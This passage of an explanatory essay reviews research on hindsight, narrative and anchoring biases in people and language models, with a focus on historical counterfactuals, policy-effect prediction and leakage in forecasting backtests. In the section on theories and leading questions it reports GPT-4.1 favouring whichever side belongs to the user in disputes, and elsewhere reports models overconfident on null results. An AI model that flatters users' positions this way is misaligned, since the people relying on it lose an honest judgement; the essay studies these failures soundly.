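| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | 57.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 9.9 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

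Each group gave the ending it had read a higher probability than did the students who read no ending. False endings also had this effect, so the students cannot have been drawing on real knowledge of the war. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, some about a riot in Atlanta or a patient in psychotherapy. Naming an outcome raised the probability readers gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds.

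The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won.

Fischhoff then told 80 other students the outcomes but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing them. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than the earlier rise. A third group guessed what uninformed students had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points.

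Some increase can be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. In Fischhoff's example, a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars should raise the estimate of 50% after another Gurkha victory. However, this does not justify the increase among students who tried and failed to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment. One, from 2021, replicated the effect with 890 participants and found a shift of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, which also looked at symptoms of depression, did not find the effect. Hindsight bias is probably real, given the size of the successful replication and the many related studies, but the figure of 10.8 points should not be treated as a constant.

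### Experts and the Cuban missile crisis

Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, asked experts on world politics about close calls, moments when history might easily have gone another way. The experts tended to reject close calls that undermined their preferred explanations of the past, especially if they strongly wanted simple, settled explanations. They were more willing to accept close calls that excused their own failed predictions.

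Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found the same resistance and then tried to weaken it. In one case, they asked experts how likely the peaceful ending of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had been, and how likely the more violent alternatives had been. The experts judged the alternatives more probable when they were broken down into more specific scenarios, and the probabilities of all the outcomes then added up to more than 100%.

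In an invented example, an expert might put peace at 70% and "some kind of war" at 30%. Asked separately about a local clash, a conventional war beyond Cuba and a nuclear exchange, the same expert might give 20%, 15% and 10%. Each figure seems small, but together they make war 45% likely, which brings the total with peace to 115%.

This is a form of narrative bias, which means favoring an explanation more than the evidence supports because it makes a good story. It works against hindsight bias, so correcting one can easily lead to the other. In a class on forecasting published by Edge (2015), Tetlock described E. H. Carr's refusal to consider alternatives as "almost a prescription for hindsight bias". But the experts who considered many alternatives in detail made incoherent judgments. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both why the crisis ended peacefully and how it might not have, then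 reconciling the two answers.

### Outcomes stated in the prompt

Few studies give a language model the same case with and without its outcome, and none of those described here uses historical events as Fischhoff did. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. The model estimates a value twice, once with the true value revealed and once without. If its estimate is closer to the true value when that value is revealed, it shows hindsight bias.

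The most informative test is more recent. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. The models estimated how likely each consequence was, first without knowing what happened. In a separate conversation they learned that one of the two had occurred, with an instruction to set this aside and predict "from the situation alone". The measure of hindsight is the average difference:

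shift = probability after learning the outcome − probability without it

A positive shift means hindsight bias. Jhang formally tested for this bias in four set-ups (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort). In all four, the shift was slightly negative, meaning the models judged a consequence a little less likely after learning that it had happened. Without the instruction to ignore the outcome, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini at the higher setting. So the instruction had an effect, and the models may have overcorrected, though Jhang does not settle the cause of the negative shift.

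The models did much better than Fischhoff's students. However, the everyday situations they were given are only a sentence or two long, which leaves little to reinterpret. An account of a war has a dozen facts whose importance can change once the reader knows who won. The situations also come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

Hindsight can also enter through the choice of facts. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines medical tests for language models built from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have treated the patient. Models identified the diagnosis much more easily from this kind of text than from a reconstruction of what was on record when the patient arrived. The difference is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, since the fuller text may also include facts the doctors knew from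 the start.

Histories of July 1914 have the same problem. Historians knew that a war followed and chose the telegrams and troop movements that explain it. If someone deleted every mention of the war from such an account, the remaining details would still give a model a strong hint of the outcome.

### Outcomes stored in the weights

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, also encode many outcomes that are not in the prompt. Researchers can leave an outcome out of the prompt, but they cannot easily hide one that is already in the weights.

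*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) shows how to hide information in the prompt. The experiment was about discrimination, not history. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also asked for each decision with those details removed, which showed what the model would decide without them.

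The experiment measured how far each answer was from this blind one in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of one logit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. GPT-4.1's answers were 3.85 logits away on average when it had the details and no instruction about them. Telling it to ignore the details increased the distance to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided if it did not know them increased it to 9.24. When the conversation included a rewritten case without the details, and GPT-4.1 had to answer from that version alone, the distance was still 7.25. Every instruction also moved the Qwen model's answers further from its blind ones.

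The instructions partly reduced the average favouritism towards particular groups. But the models were bad at working out what they would have said without the information they had, which is the task Fischhoff gave his students.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a way to send the case, without the details, to a fresh copy of themselves. The models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and their decisions were closer to the blind ones than with any of the instructions. People cannot consult a version of themselves that never learned the details.

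A fresh copy of the model doesn't have the earlier conversation in its context, but it has the same weights and therefore the same information about the First World War. Using a fresh copy can exclude an invented ending or the user's own opinion, but not the fact that war broke out in 1914.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives an example of how confidently a model can recall an outcome. Researchers gave a model only the company and the date, and asked whether Amazon's capital spending went up or down in the third quarter of 2020. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.97. Spending did rise, from 5.5% of assets to 9.0%.

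Such knowledge can affect a judgement even when the question does not ask for it. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models monthly snapshots of American economic data and asked for predictions about the direction of markets. The snapshots contained only figures available at the time. Jia compared 11 months of crisis, including the autumn of 2008, with 36 calm months, and calculated how much more often each model predicted a fall in the crisis months. He did this with and without the date:

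effect of the date = (crisis − calm, with the date) − (crisis − calm, without it)

Adding the date increased the gap by 21.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 32.6 for Claude Sonnet 5. The effect was clear in all six 2026 models and in none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. When the month fell after a model's training cutoff, adding the date made little difference, as one would expect if the effect comes from memory.

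Jia also attached false dates, five and a half years off, to the real data. The models still tended to predict a fall when figures from a different month were labelled "September 2008". Sonnet 5's gap between crisis and calm was 45 points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones, and GPT-5.5's was 16 points larger.

This shows that a famous date can outweigh the evidence a model has been given, but it does not prove that the models used knowledge of what happened next. An economist who believed the false date might also have been gloomy, because September 2008 was already a frightening month. Jia accepts that the effect may come from general knowledge of a period. "July 1914" is at least as famous a date, and a question about the archduke's survival will almost always mention or imply it.

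Removing the date offers limited protection. When Jia asked GPT-5.5 to date the unlabelled data, it gave the right year for every month before its cutoff. Simulated ignorance, which means asking a model to pretend it does not know what came later, is also unreliable in forecasting.

### Causes and the order of a story

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested whether the order in which a narrative presents events affects what a model takes to be the cause. Stories usually present causes before effects, but a historian may begin with the outbreak of war and work backwards. Three of the researchers later wrote the study with the question about the Eiffel Tower.

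Language models made up chains of events and wrote about 2,500 short stories based on them. In one chain, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The story in causal order began with the exhibition, while the reversed one began with the fundraiser and explained that the wine tasting had made it possible. Both stated every causal link. When researchers who had not seen the chains read 100 of the stories, they recovered the right order 98% of the time.

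The models then answered questions about whether one event had caused another. GPT-4o did very well on stories told in causal order and much worse on reversed ones, often treating whatever came first in the text as the cause. The problem grew with longer stories. Neither asking it to reason step by step nor giving it worked examples solved the problem.

Prior knowledge caused a similar failure. For this test, Yamin and colleagues used causal links drawn from Wikipedia and other web pages, some of which conflicted with what the model believed. In one chain, the erosion of a stream bank led eventually to higher prices. These are the percentages of correct answers:

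| Story | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Causal graph only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, fits prior knowledge | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model, conflicts with it | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Real sentences, fits prior knowledge | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Real sentences, conflicts with it | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the last column, the model listed all the causal links in the story as a graph, and the researchers read the answer from the graph. This nearly eliminated both problems. But the improvement disappeared when they gave GPT-4o its own graph together with a reversed story and asked again, so the model could extract the causal links from the story but did not use them when answering.

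Someone with a historical question could copy this method by asking a model to list the causal links in an account, then working from the list alone. However, Yamin and colleagues tested stories about what did happen, not counterfactuals. The models date from 2024, and it is unclear how much of the problem remains in current ones.

Narrative bias is broader than mistaking the first event for the cause. A closer test of it is whether added detail makes a claim seem more likely, as it did for the experts on Cuba. "A and B" can never be more likely than B alone, but people often judge it more likely when A fits the story. In one of Jhang's examples, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and records every bird he sees. The question is how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. The club fits the description, but adding it cannot make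 the claim more likely than truck driving alone.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting avoided this mistake on average. Jhang also cites a study in which GPT-5 made it in 18.8% of its judgements and people in 58.5%. When Jhang asked for the probabilities in separate conversations instead of together, the models rated the combined claim 2 to 3 points higher relative to the single one. It would be easy to run the Cuban missile crisis test on a language model by asking for the probability of a peaceful ending, then of increasingly specific wars, and checking whether the total stays at 100%. That would be more relevant to historical counterfactuals than a question about a birdwatcher.

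### Theories of history and leading questions

A user can also influence an answer by telling the model which theory to apply. Ljubiša Bojić tested this in *Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?* by having two language models make 600 forecasts of whether 20 invented nations would collapse. The models used four theories of history, each with its own way of forecasting collapse.

One theory flipped seven forecasts towards collapse and none the other way. The ranking of the nations barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98, so the theory mostly made the models more pessimistic about all the nations rather than helping them pick out different ones as vulnerable.

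Forecasts can change a lot and still correlate highly with the original ones. If a theory added 15 points to every nation's forecast chance of collapse, the correlation would be exactly 1. The nations would keep the same order of risk, but if the original forecasts were well calibrated, the new probabilities would be 15 points too high and the expected Brier score would worsen by 0.15², or 0.0225.

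Invented nations are a good control because a model's training data contains no record of their fate. A forecast about Austria-Hungary, by contrast, might draw on records of the empire's collapse in 1918. If the researcher changes only the theory, a change in the forecast must come from the theory or from random variation between answers.

However, an invented nation has no true outcome, so the experiment cannot show which theory forecast best. Real countries also have names, dates and a large literature, which might make a model harder to sway or might reinforce a theory that historians have already applied to them. The stable ranking is less impressive if some nations were obviously healthier than others, since most sensible methods would then rank them similarly.

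Tetlock and Lebow's experts also gave answers that fitted their theories, but they had held those theories for years. A language model will adopt a theory when the prompt asks it to, so a user can easily check how much an answer depends on the theory by asking the same question under several. If the model puts the chance of war without the assassination at 30% under one theory and 70% under another, the answer depends mainly on the theory.

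A user's own opinion can have a similar effect. Christian and Mazor gave models 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over the washing-up, and included both sides' accounts in full. They changed only which account belonged to the user. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.3 logits higher on average when that position was the user's. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic led it to favour the other side.

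A fresh copy given neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" helped here too, but did not remove the bias. Both models followed the copy more often when it agreed with the user. For a historical question, it is simpler not to say which answer one hopes for.

Irrelevant numbers are less of a problem for the strongest models. Jhang showed models a high or low figure, described as the output of a random number generator, before asking for a quantity. He measured its influence with an index:

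index = (ln *high estimate* − ln *low estimate*) ÷ (ln *high number* − ln *low number*)

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, while Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, scored about 0.95. The stronger models may have scored lower partly because they already knew many of the answers, which they would not with a counterfactual.

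### Attempts to correct the biases

The simplest remedy is a prompt that warns the model about a bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompts reduced the tendency to pick the first option in a list, improving that score by 40.5 points. But they worsened judgement biases, such as being swayed by irrelevant numbers or money already spent, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points. The test did not include hindsight bias, but that is also a judgement bias, so there is little reason to expect a general warning to fix it.

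Huang and colleagues also found patterns in the models' internal activity that distinguished biased from unbiased conditions. Adjusting that activity to counteract the patterns reduced biased responses by 26 to 32%. The adjustment barely reduced Llama's general ability but lowered Qwen's scores by up to 19 points on some measures. The method requires access to a model's weights, so ordinary users of commercial models cannot apply it.

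Averaging several estimates from the same person can make that person's judgements more accurate. Jhang tried this with models by asking for five estimates in one response, each with a weight. For the birdwatching truck driver, GPT-6.1 Sol gave five figures between 0.5% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%, compared with its earlier single answer of 2%.

Giving five estimates did not reliably help across the study. Of the 45 tests Jhang specified in advance, which covered several biases, only one showed an effect clearly larger than the minimum he had set as meaningful, and that effect was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, giving five estimates moved its answer about 10 points further from the correct answer of 100%. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got about 4 points closer. In the hindsight test, the five-estimate format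 increased the shift for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting by about 4 points, in the direction of hindsight bias.

A follow-up experiment on other tasks found that asking for weights raised errors by 2 to 4 points, while using those weights in the average changed errors by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from the request itself. Five estimates in one response are not independent, because the model writes each one after seeing the earlier ones. These results do not rule out that averaging answers from separate conversations or different models could help.

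A user might instead ask a model to check a historical account for hindsight before relying on it. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested a similar task on 50 news articles in which trained annotators had marked passages likely to trigger any of nine biases in a reader. One of the nine was hindsight bias, which was marked where a passage made an outcome seem to have been predictable. Six leading models were nearly as good as people at identifying which biases an article contained, but much worse at finding the passages. The best model scored 0.22 at this on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 for the agreement between two annotators. Hindsight was also hard for the annotators, whose agreement on where it occurred was only 0.33, the lowest for any of the nine biases.

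## Predicting the measured effects of past policies

Economists have estimated the effects of some past decisions, and their estimates are the best available standard for checking claims about historical causation. Many come from natural experiments, which use a similar place that the change did not affect to estimate what would have happened without it.

In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after the increase. Full-time employment in New Jersey rose slightly, although most economists expected a higher minimum wage to reduce employment (*Methods of getting results from real-world experiments win 2021 economics Nobel*, Science News, 2021). Card shared the 2021 economics Nobel for work of this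 kind.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Here it is with invented figures for the average number of workers in a restaurant:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| Pennsylvania | 23 | 21 | −2 |

effect = (21 − 20) − (21 − 23) = 3

Restaurants in Pennsylvania lost two workers each. If those in New Jersey would also have lost two without the wage rise, they would have gone from 20 workers to 18. They had 21, so the rise added an estimated three jobs per restaurant. Looking only at New Jersey would have given an estimate of one job, and comparing the two states only after the rise would have shown no effect.

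The figure of 18 is a historical counterfactual, and it depends on the assumption that employment would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both states. Nobody can observe whether that is true, but researchers can check whether employment in the two states moved together in earlier years and look for anything else that affected only one of them. The result is still an estimate, but a much firmer one than a historian's judgement about 1914.

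### The direction of an effect

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a test for language models built from this kind of research. It uses 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers published in eight leading journals. Language models extracted the findings, and three economics professors checked a sample of 206. The professors judged the recorded direction of the effect to be at least mostly right in 98% of the sample.

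A question describes the setting of a study in about 100 words and names a treatment and an outcome, such as a minimum wage rise and employment. The model has to say which of four results the study reported: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or a mixed result, for example because the effect differed between groups. There are three tasks:

- Predict the result from the setting alone (1,807 questions).
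- Predict it after reading what another study found for the same or a comparable treatment and outcome in a different setting (415 pairs of studies).
- Do the same after the researchers have falsified the other study's result (1,245 questions).

Lee and colleagues tested 19 models. On the first task, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest in economics, at about 84%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in finance, at about 83%. All 19 models averaged 69% in economics and 67% in finance. A simple statistical classifier that used only the words in the question got about 47% right in each field, so the models were using more than vocabulary. The models did slightly better than average on economic history, answering 78% of 63 questions correctly.

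Much of this accuracy came from general knowledge of how such things usually turn out. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting from 273 questions, mean accuracy fell only from 73.6% to 68.0%. General knowledge is a reasonable basis for predicting the result of a typical study, but the particular circumstances usually matter more in a historical counterfactual. When GPT-4o was given no setting and allowed to answer "unknown", it did so for only 7% of the economics questions and 9% of the finance questions.

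The models were worst at recognising that a policy had made no measurable difference. On average across the tasks, they identified 77.6% of the increases, 64.0% of the decreases and 35.2% of the mixed results, but only 19.16% of the null results.

Some of this may be sensible guessing, because null results are uncommon in leading journals and a model that is unsure will usually score better by naming a direction. A null result can also mean that the study was too small to detect a real effect. But GPT-4o was also overconfident. On finance questions where the study had found no effect, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

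A model that rarely predicts that a policy made little difference may also exaggerate the importance of whatever historical event a user asks about. History could often have gone much the same way without the event. For example, if another Balkan crisis would have started a general war in the autumn of 1914 anyway, preventing the assassination at Sarajevo would have made little difference.

### Carrying a precedent to a new case

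People often reason about history from precedent. Austria and Russia came close to war in the winter of 1912–13 but avoided it, so someone might conclude that they would also have kept the peace in 1914 if the archduke had lived. EconCausal's second task tests this kind of inference. One question gives the model a finding from a field experiment in Jiangxi province, China, where higher subsidies led more people to take up insurance. The model then has to predict whether higher subsidies had the same effect in CommCare, a subsidised insurance exchange in the United States.

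The two studies had different results in 124 of the 415 pairs, and in 50 of these the effects ran in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with the related study, with an unrelated one, and with none. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| | No example | Unrelated example | Related example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both studies had the same result | 83.3 | 79.4 | 87.7 |
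| The studies had different results | 55.8 | 51.8 | 44.3 |

When a related study's result differed from the correct answer, seeing that study reduced the models' mean accuracy by 11.54 points, to 44.27%. The models gave the related study's result almost as often as the correct one. An unrelated study reduced accuracy by only about four points, so most of the drop came from following the related study rather than from the extra text.

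A precedent therefore helped a little when it applied and hurt a lot when it did not. If *p* is the share of precedents that carry over to the new case, showing one improves accuracy on average only if

4.42 × *p* > 11.54 × (1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above about 72%. In EconCausal it was 70%, and the examples made almost no difference to overall accuracy (74.75% with them, 75.10% without). Lee and colleagues had matched the treatments and outcomes in each pair fairly closely. Most historical analogies are looser than that, including the comparisons with past technologies that people make in AI policy, so a smaller share of them may carry over.

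In the third task, Lee and colleagues tested how much the stated result of a related study affects the models' predictions. They changed only that result, replacing it with each of the three wrong ones in turn. The models changed their prediction at least once in 49% of cases, and their mean accuracy on the task was 58.7%. GPT-5 models improved when reasoning effort rose from minimal to low, but did not improve consistently at higher levels.

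However, the best model did far better than the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.6% of the differing cases right, compared with 66.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 13.7% for the small Qwen3 8B. Language models can therefore avoid most of these mistakes. Newer models have since come out.

Gemini may have recognised some of the studies. In a separate check on 68 questions from the first task, it correctly named the paper's title, an author and the journal for 78% of the questions, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% for GPT-5.2. Lee and colleagues found no reliable link between naming a paper and answering correctly, but Gemini failed to name the paper on only about 15 questions, which left few for comparison. Gemini's overall accuracy on the second task was still 82% on 101 new pairs in which the study to be predicted came out after August 2025, compared with 91% on the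 original pairs. The new pairs also differed from the original ones in other ways.

Economists also find the task hard. Three of them answered ten questions from each task and got 47.2% of the differing cases right, compared with 36.3% for the commercial models on the same questions. Across all the questions from the second task, the economists scored 70.0% and the models 68.9%. The sample is far too small to establish who is better. But the economists' difficulty fits with how little findings in development economics generalise from one setting to another, which the economist Eva Vivalt discussed in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea (2021).

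Anyone who wants to use a precedent should first ask the model about the new case without mentioning the precedent. If adding the precedent changes the answer a lot, the user can ask which conditions the two cases share and whether the earlier result depended on them.

### Counterintuitive and politically contested effects

Policies sometimes have the opposite effect to the one most people would expect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested whether language models fail on such cases, using 40 published findings. For example, lateness rose at day-care centres that fined parents for collecting children late, and violent crime fell when violent films came out. Four models answered a question about each finding ten times under each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers.

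In 26 of the cases, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. They were right 68.2% of the time when the true effect was obvious and 69.0% when it was counterintuitive, so counterintuitive findings were no harder overall. Asking the models to reason step by step, instead of asking a plain question, raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the obvious cases but only 13.8 on the counterintuitive ones. From this, He concludes that the models' reasoning only partly overcomes their first intuition.

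That may be true of some models, but GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of these counterintuitive answers right, compared with 43.2% for the older GPT-4.1. There were also only eight such cases, and the three people who checked the labels often disagreed about what was intuitive. Because He deliberately chose prominent studies, a high score could partly reflect memory. Accuracy did not depend on how often other papers had cited a study. He takes this as evidence against simple recall, though it is weak evidence because nearly all the studies are well known.

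The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. When He added an invented claim that analysts agreed the policy had had no effect, accuracy on the 26 cases fell from 72% to 34%. Telling a model that it was an experienced econometrician also lowered accuracy, to 53%, mainly because the model then answered "no significant change" too often. So a user could not fix the problem with null results just by telling the model to be an expert.

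Political expectations could also affect the answers. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) picked out 1,056 EconCausal findings on which supporters of government intervention and of free markets would expect different results. The commercial models averaged 60.8% accuracy on these and 74.5% on the rest. They were right 72.5% of the time when the evidence favoured the interventionist expectation and 64.1% when it favoured the market one. Seventeen of the 20 models had a gap in this direction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a slight gap in the opposite direction.

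The gap remained at 9.5 points across all the models after Lee and colleagues matched the questions for difficulty. Ideology may not explain the whole gap, because the interventionist expectation was correct 58% of the time in the data, and the models' predictions favoured it about as often. Either way, answers about what would have happened without the New Deal are likely to be less reliable than answers to questions that do not divide people politically.

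### Choosing what to compare

Economists also have to work out how to measure an effect. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using 744 published social science studies. The model reads about a policy and its background, then proposes a study design, including the statistical method, the groups to compare and the other factors to control for. A grader scores the proposal by how closely it matches the published design.

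The main test used 74 papers from 2025, to limit the risk that they were in the models' training data. GPT-5.1 had the best total, 0.578 out of 1, but scored only 49.3% on choosing the method. Always proposing difference-in-differences would have matched the published choice more often, since 42 of the 74 studies (57%) used it. GPT-5.1 scored 0.535 on defining the groups to compare. A system of several cooperating agents, which plans the study, tries it on simulated data and criticises the result, raised GPT-5.1's total to 0.665.

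There is often more than one good way to study a policy, so models may have lost some marks for proposing reasonable alternatives. InterveneBench also does not test whether a model can predict a policy's effect. But choosing a comparison group means deciding what best represents the world without the policy, which is similar to what a historian does when specifying a counterfactual. A model might reproduce the finding that minimum wage rises often cause few job losses without being able to identify a comparison that would show it.

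### New results and the size of effects

EconCausal and He's test mostly use papers that were public before the models were trained. Journals also prefer clear and surprising results, so the findings are a selected sample. The direction of an effect is also easier to predict than its size. Knowing that a policy would have saved lives does little to help someone decide whether it was worth the cost if the number could be either ten or ten thousand.

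Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, largely answers these objections. Economists often register a detailed plan for a study before they know the result. Vivalt gave these plans to models without internet access and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. She scored the forecasts against results that came out after the models' training cutoffs, using 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

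To compare different outcomes, Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers. On a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be an error of 0.8 points. Many of the true effects were small too, so the error means more next to that of a simple forecast:

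| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. This is more encouraging than EconCausal's results on null effects. When a study finds no effect, a model that has to choose a category may wrongly answer "increase", but a model forecasting the size of the effect can give a number close to zero, with a range that extends to both sides of zero.

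Leakage probably does not explain the result. The forecasts still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed the papers the models had predicted best, where leakage was most likely. Selection is harder to rule out. Registering a plan limits researchers' freedom to report only striking results, but Vivalt could use only outcomes that the papers reported and that she could match to the plan. Studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast, and few historical counterfactuals have such detailed plans.

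Other evidence on predicting the size of effects is less favourable. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that were not public before its training cutoff, but systematically overestimated their size. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results made by people and found that they also overestimated effects on average. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

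Language models can also fail badly when they simulate people. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compares models' predictions with the results of trials of COVID-19 vaccination campaigns in Sweden and rural Ghana. Some models' predicted vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points, and their estimates of the campaigns' effects varied erratically in size and direction. In Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines, models trained further on data from a pilot could predict who would get vaccinated. But a standard regression on those attitudes worked about as well, and the models had not learned how the campaign changed people's decisions. A model may similarly be able to describe the Europe of 1914 in detail without being able to predict what would have changed if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived.

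How well a language model predicts also depends on the outcome. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) calculated how many real observations a conventional statistical method needs to predict as well as a language model given none. The number was about 20 for Americans' hourly wages and about 600 for whether they owned a home. Good predictions of one outcome are therefore weak evidence of good predictions of another, even for the same people in the same year.

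### From local effects to wars

These results apply most directly to historical counterfactuals that resemble the studies, such as what would have happened to employment in a state without a particular law, or to a town without its railway. Many other states and towns can serve as comparisons, and a model has probably read about similar cases.

The outbreak of war in 1914 has no comparison group. Card and Krueger could compare New Jersey with Pennsylvania because New Jersey's minimum-wage law had little effect on Pennsylvania's restaurants. In 1914 each European power was reacting to the others, so a change in Vienna would soon have affected decisions in Berlin and St Petersburg. The wage rise also left most of the American economy as it was, so past experience was still a good guide to how restaurants would behave. A general war changes governments, borders and economies, and with them the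 patterns a model would use to predict what comes next.

Jones and Olken's comparison of successful and failed assassination attempts comes closer, since it is a natural experiment on events like the one in Sarajevo. Researchers could test whether a model predicts the results, and the model might do well. To answer the question about 1914, though, it would also have to judge whether the average effect held in that case. Most of the models in EconCausal had trouble carrying a finding from one setting to another in this way, and no later study can show whether a model's judgment about 1914 is right.

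## Backtests and the leakage of known outcomes

Most wars and elections have no comparison group, but researchers can at least check whether a model would have predicted what did happen. A backtest does this with events that are already over:

1. The researchers pick a date in the past, such as 1 January 2023.
2. They collect questions that were open on that date and now have an answer, such as whether a new country would join NATO in 2023.
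3. They ask a model for probabilities, and try to limit it to information from before that date.
4. They compare the probabilities with what happened, usually with the Brier score.

A backtest gives results the same day and can cover hundreds of events, but it is difficult to keep the known outcomes from the model. They can leak through its training text or search results, and a model with access to them can do well without being able to forecast.

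### How the answers get in

Many forecasting systems let a model search the web, with a filter meant to exclude anything published after the chosen date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, collected examples of these filters failing. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting results to January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Publishers often update a page without changing its date, or surround an old article with new headlines and comments.

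The ranking of search results can also hint at later events, even if every page listed is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The search engine had probably learned since then that people who search for Wuhan want to read about the institute.

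In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff date. Pages revealed the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Forecasts made with clean pages had a Brier score of 0.24, about what a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, while forecasts made with badly leaking pages scored better, at 0.10.

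Even with search turned off, outcomes can leak through the training text. Researchers usually try to avoid this by using only events from after a model's stated training cutoff, but companies publish these dates to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the training text contains nothing later. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it normally answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

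A question can also give away its own answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another were easy for a similar reason. Questions written afterwards from news reports give away even more. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance.

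### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

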